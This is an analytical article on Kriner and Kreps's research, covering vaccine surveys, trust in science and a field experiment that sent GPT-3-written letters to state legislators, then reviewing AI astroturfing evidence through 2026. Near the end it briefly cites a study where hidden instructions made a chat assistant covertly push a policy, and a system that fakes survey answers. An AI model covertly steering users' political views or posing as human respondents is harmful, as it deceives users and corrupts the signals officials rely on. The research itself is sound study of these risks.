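Kreps and colleagues estimated that 71% of people would be willing to take one of the most attractive vaccines, and 40% would be willing to take one of the least attractive. With other characteristics held constant, Black respondents were 10 percentage points less willing than others, and women were 8 points less willing than men. Democrats were more willing than Republicans, who were more willing than independents.

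### Trust in science

Kreps and Kriner also studied how people react when scientists are unsure or when politicians attack scientists' work. In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in 2020, they varied what participants read about COVID-19 projections and who criticized those projections.

Criticism from Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. In the Clean Power Plan experiment, by contrast, the critics' party made no difference. Democrats usually defended scientific advice during the pandemic, so their criticism may have been more surprising and therefore more convincing.

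Stressing a projection's uncertainty lowered trust in some cases. Playing it down could raise support for policies based on the science, but that gain could shrink or become a loss when the projection later changed. Scientists who want to keep the public's trust over a long crisis therefore have some reason to admit what they don't know, even if doing so lowers trust at first.

### What people say and what they do

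Participants in the conjoint experiment read about imaginary vaccines, which is quite different from deciding whether to get a real one. They didn't have to book an appointment, argue with relatives or face an employer who required the shot. People may also pay more attention to a vaccine's country of origin in a short list of features than they would at a pharmacy.

The sample was another limitation. A company called Lucid recruited people online and used quotas to match the country in age, sex and other characteristics. Quotas can't ensure that people who take online surveys trust medicine as much as everyone else does. Some respondents also rush through the questions, and more recently some may let AI answer for them. Random assignment still makes the comparisons between vaccines fairly trustworthy, but not the overall share of people who would accept one, so Kreps and colleagues didn't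 estimate how many Americans would get vaccinated.

By May 2023, about four in five Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, according to the CDC, more than the survey's 71% for one of its most attractive vaccines. The comparison is loose because the first vaccines did better in trials than any in the experiment, many employers required them, and the national figure includes children. When Kreps and Kriner studied AI-written letters, they had a firmer measure in whether legislators' offices replied.

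## A field experiment on legislators, and his views on AI and democracy

Kriner has done his work on AI with Sarah Kreps, an early academic collaborator of OpenAI. Blackwood reports that Kreps wondered what malicious actors could do with powerful language models. One possibility was that a foreign government could shift a legislature's agenda by sending large volumes of email that seemed to come from constituents. This question fell within Kriner's field because he had spent his career studying how officials respond to the public. He and Kreps ran the field experiment throughout 2020, the same year as their pandemic surveys.

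### How the experiment worked

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Undergraduates associated with the Cornell Political Union, a student-run group, wrote right-wing and left-wing letters to legislators on each issue. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 one student letter for each side of each issue, 12 in total, and had it write 100 new letters for each side, or 1,200 in all.

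Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes how the researchers created plausible sender names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the Census. They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, so they could space out the letters and avoid looking like spammers. A program then sent a student or AI letter every other day, until each legislator had received about five.

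Kreps and Kriner treated the reply rate as a measure of how credible the letters were, because they thought a busy legislator wouldn't answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. Political scientists had already used replies to look for discrimination by writing to legislators under Black, Hispanic or Muslim names.

Because the experiment depended on deceiving people who hadn't agreed to take part, Cornell gave the design an extra ethics review. Afterward the researchers told legislators what they had done. Going by the reply rates, offices had sent about 5,300 answers to people who didn't exist, which is a real burden on small staffs. A critical column in a West Virginia newspaper, The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), wrongly said that AI had generated all the letters.

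### Results by issue

Offices replied to 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. Legislators received equal numbers of the two on average, so an even split of the 32,398 emails gives about 16,200 of each:

(0.173 − 0.154) × 16,200 ≈ 308

The AI letters got about 300 fewer replies. The gap was statistically significant, but Kreps and Kriner considered it small in practice. It looks a little larger in relative terms, since offices were 11% less likely to answer an AI letter than a student's.

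The reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. The AI letters got a higher reply rate on education, though the difference could be due to chance. Offices answered fewer of the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

For those last three issues, Kreps and Kriner put the gap at 4 percentage points in their Brookings commentary but at an average of 2 points in an essay later that year. The first figure fits the overall result much better. If each issue got about the same number of letters, three gaps of 4 points and three of roughly zero average out to 2, close to the 1.9 they found. Three gaps of 2 points would give an overall gap of only 1. They also give the number of emails as about 35,000 in the essay and 32,398 in their earlier account.

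A gap of 4 percentage points is fairly big when the average reply rate is 17%. If student letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes did about as well as student letters in general, AI letters on those issues were nearly a quarter less likely to get a reply. Random assignment doesn't show why. GPT-3 may have sounded artificial on those subjects, or it may just have written less persuasive letters.

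### From a reply to belief

A former New York congressman who works at Cornell wrote in The New Republic article *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* that the legislators "were conned by code." His article prints the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. Kreps and Kriner print the same openings in their commentary with the labels reversed, so someone who knew about the experiment evidently mixed them up.

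An office can reply to a letter without believing that a constituent wrote it. In one AI-written letter, a sender named Rebecca Johnson claimed to be a single father. The legislator noticed the mismatch and wrote back to ask whether the sender's name was really Rebecca and to request a meeting. Another legislator, by contrast, thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for supporting access to reproductive health care.

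Many offices may not have been judging the letters. GPT-3 had particular trouble writing consistent right-wing letters on gun control, such as the Rebecca letter, yet AI and student letters on that issue did equally well. A staff member who skims the first line and sends a standard answer would produce this result. Careless readers are as useful to an astroturfing campaign as fooled ones, but the remedy is different, since teaching staff to recognize AI prose won't help if they don't have time to read.

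The student letters are also an imperfect stand-in for real mail. Nearly all the students lived outside the districts they were writing to. Several legislators said afterward that they ignored emails from people who didn't identify themselves as local, and some had districts so small that an unfamiliar name was reason enough to ignore an email. One said his constituents "write like they talk" and that the AI letters were too formal. Some of these clues would have counted against the students as well. GPT-3 did nearly as well as the Cornell undergraduates, but it might have done quite a bit worse than actual constituents.

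### From a reply to influence

Kriner's concern about policy rests on an older idea that because writing a letter takes effort, a legislator who receives many letters on one subject can infer that some voters care a lot about it. If a machine can write the letters with almost no human effort, the legislator can no longer infer this from their number.

It is unclear how much legislators act on mail. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, congressional staff describe sorting messages by topic, counting them and sending thank-you letters that explain the member's position. Very little of this work is designed to bring constituents' opinions into policy decisions. But the former congressman recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a count of emails and calls. A fake letter could be included in such a count even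 if no one replied to it.

Constituent mail was a poor guide to public opinion even before language models existed. Education is among the most consistent predictors of who takes part in politics, and Neblo (2025) estimated in testimony to Congress that about one in seven American adults contacts their member in a given year. Even that volume regularly overwhelms staff.

Five letters spread over several days can't show how a legislator would respond to thousands arriving before a vote. That many might sway the legislator more, or they might make the office suspicious. A 2025 dispute in Southern California comes closer to the campaign Kreps and Kriner had in mind. The region's air quality board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to impose fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The emails came through CiviClick, a company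 that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5.

Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline overstates the evidence. The reporters couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI, and the board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue. When the agency's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, only five answered. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

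Three people are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorized, but even a few would be serious. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that state lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate. The three people who disowned their emails were real, unlike the names in the Cornell experiment, so a legislator who looked for a familiar name or a local address would have found nothing wrong.

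### The 2023 essay

In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) used the email experiment as part of a broader argument that generative AI threatens representation, accountability and trust. The essay appeared in the October issue of the Journal of Democracy, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

The experiment bears directly on representation. Officials can respond to what citizens want only if they know what that is, and fake letters make it harder to find out. Fake comments create the same problem for federal agencies, which have to invite public comments before they adopt most rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. One campaign for repeal generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student who opposed repeal submitted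 about 7 million with a script. Investigators noticed because only 6% of the comments were unique. A language model can word every comment differently, so they couldn't count on finding repeated wording again.

Accountability depends on voters knowing what officials have done. Kreps and Kriner feared that easily produced, targeted misinformation could distort this knowledge so much that voters could no longer use elections to judge the government. The posts Russian operatives used to try to influence the 2016 election contained small grammatical mistakes that ChatGPT would remove. Misinformation could also damage trust, since people surrounded by fakes may stop believing anything, or believe only their own party.

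Kreps and Kriner are less convincing on accountability than on representation. They concede in the essay that political persuasion is difficult and that misinformation often fails to change minds, which greatly weakens their warning about elections. Fake constituent mail can distort representation without persuading any voters, as long as it misleads an official about how many of them hold a view.

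Later research mostly supports this distinction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will make political content easier to produce, but doubts that it will durably change public opinion on a large scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports a field experiment that used hidden instructions to make a chat assistant bring up universal basic income. The effect on users' views was small. One experiment on one policy can't rule out larger effects elsewhere, but this one lasted eight weeks, while most survey experiments last only a few minutes.

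Kreps and Kriner write little in the essay about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They call this fear "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible" and move on to democracy. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything in its way. They cite a news report that industry leaders had warned of extinction that year, but don't answer the arguments behind the warning. Rejecting the paperclip story reveals very little about other ways people might lose control of AI, so the passage is better read as a statement of priorities than as an assessment of the risk.

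They propose several remedies. Software could detect AI-written text, AI companies could restrict what their models produce, and the public and officials could learn to recognize suspicious content. Legislators could use AI themselves to pick out inauthentic messages and sort the rest by subject. Kriner has also recommended that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings, where they "get a direct earful, at least from those most animated about an issue".

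The essay ends on the hope that, with the right precautions, democracies can withstand AI and perhaps gain from it. Kreps had also been hopeful when the experiment came out. She pointed out that the change from paper letters to email was arguably bigger than the change from email templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions had adapted to email.

### How the claims stand in 2026

Kriner doesn't appear to have commented publicly on AI since the essay, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the email experiment with a newer model. The later evidence comes from other researchers, including Kreps.

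Better models have weakened one of the defenses Kreps and Kriner described. In 2023 they argued that someone would have to check GPT-3's letters for mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of automating them. Current models rarely make mistakes like describing Rebecca as a single father, and a second model can check the first one's letters. A repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller gap, although legislators now know that AI can write such letters.

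Detection software has also improved, but it was never a complete solution. Kreps and Kriner cited accuracy rates close to 90%. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 letters an office received, and the software judged 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag 90 AI letters and 90 of the 900 human ones, so half of the flagged letters would be from people. Newer tools produce fewer false positives. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran one called Pangram on the Congressional Record and classified 25% of the documents from the latest three months as AI-generated.

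The same tool found little AI writing in two recent proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission. It rated 131 of 144 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude wrote from the institute's data. But most of those comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations writing about technical matters, and astroturfing is more likely on issues that draw mass campaigns. In June 2026, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* quoted a Bloomberg report of high volumes of comments on energy projects and environmental rules, often produced with automation and AI. Some agencies were considering ways to screen them.

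Matching near-identical comments no longer works reliably either. *DOCKET* (2026), which presents a collection of federal rulemaking comments for testing AI tools, reports that campaigns now vary their wording enough to defeat a standard method for spotting duplicates, and it describes detecting AI rewrites as an open problem.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not separate real constituents from fake ones, because real constituents use AI too. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write mock comments on a proposed policy with or without a language model. Those with the model found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher at every level of education, but they didn't report understanding the policy any better. An agency that threw out AI-written comments could exclude the people who most need help taking part. It would do better to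 check whether a real person had approved each message, as the air quality agency tried to do.

Officials have taken up AI themselves, much as Kreps and Kriner suggested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional staff use it to sort constituent mail and write speeches. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes agencies building tools to categorize public comments. Constituents may like the results. In experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, which The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarizes, more personal replies written with AI increased people's trust. Such tools may save staff time, but even an accurate count of letters no longer shows how many people cared enough to make the effort of writing one.

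When Kreps and Kriner wrote the essay, the Supreme Court was deciding whether to end Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court ended it in June 2024. Agencies now have less room to make policy by interpreting old laws, so a fake campaign for an ambitious new rule would achieve less. Agencies still have to consider comments but don't have to side with the majority, so the number of messages should matter less to them than to elected officials or a partly elected body like the California board.

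Kriner's advice to rely more on polls has become harder to follow. In the essay, he and Kreps called polls mostly immune to AI, "at least for now". In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an AI system that could complete online surveys by itself. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

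Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood had overstated the danger and confused separate risks. A newer study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots had not yet done so. Two of that study's authors and one of Rothschild's co-authors work for Prolific, which recruits people for online surveys, so they have a stake in the answer. Westwood showed that AI can fake survey answers, not that it often does. For now, a legislator can probably learn more from a decent district poll than from the inbox, especially if the pollster recruits people by phone or post instead of taking whoever signs up online.
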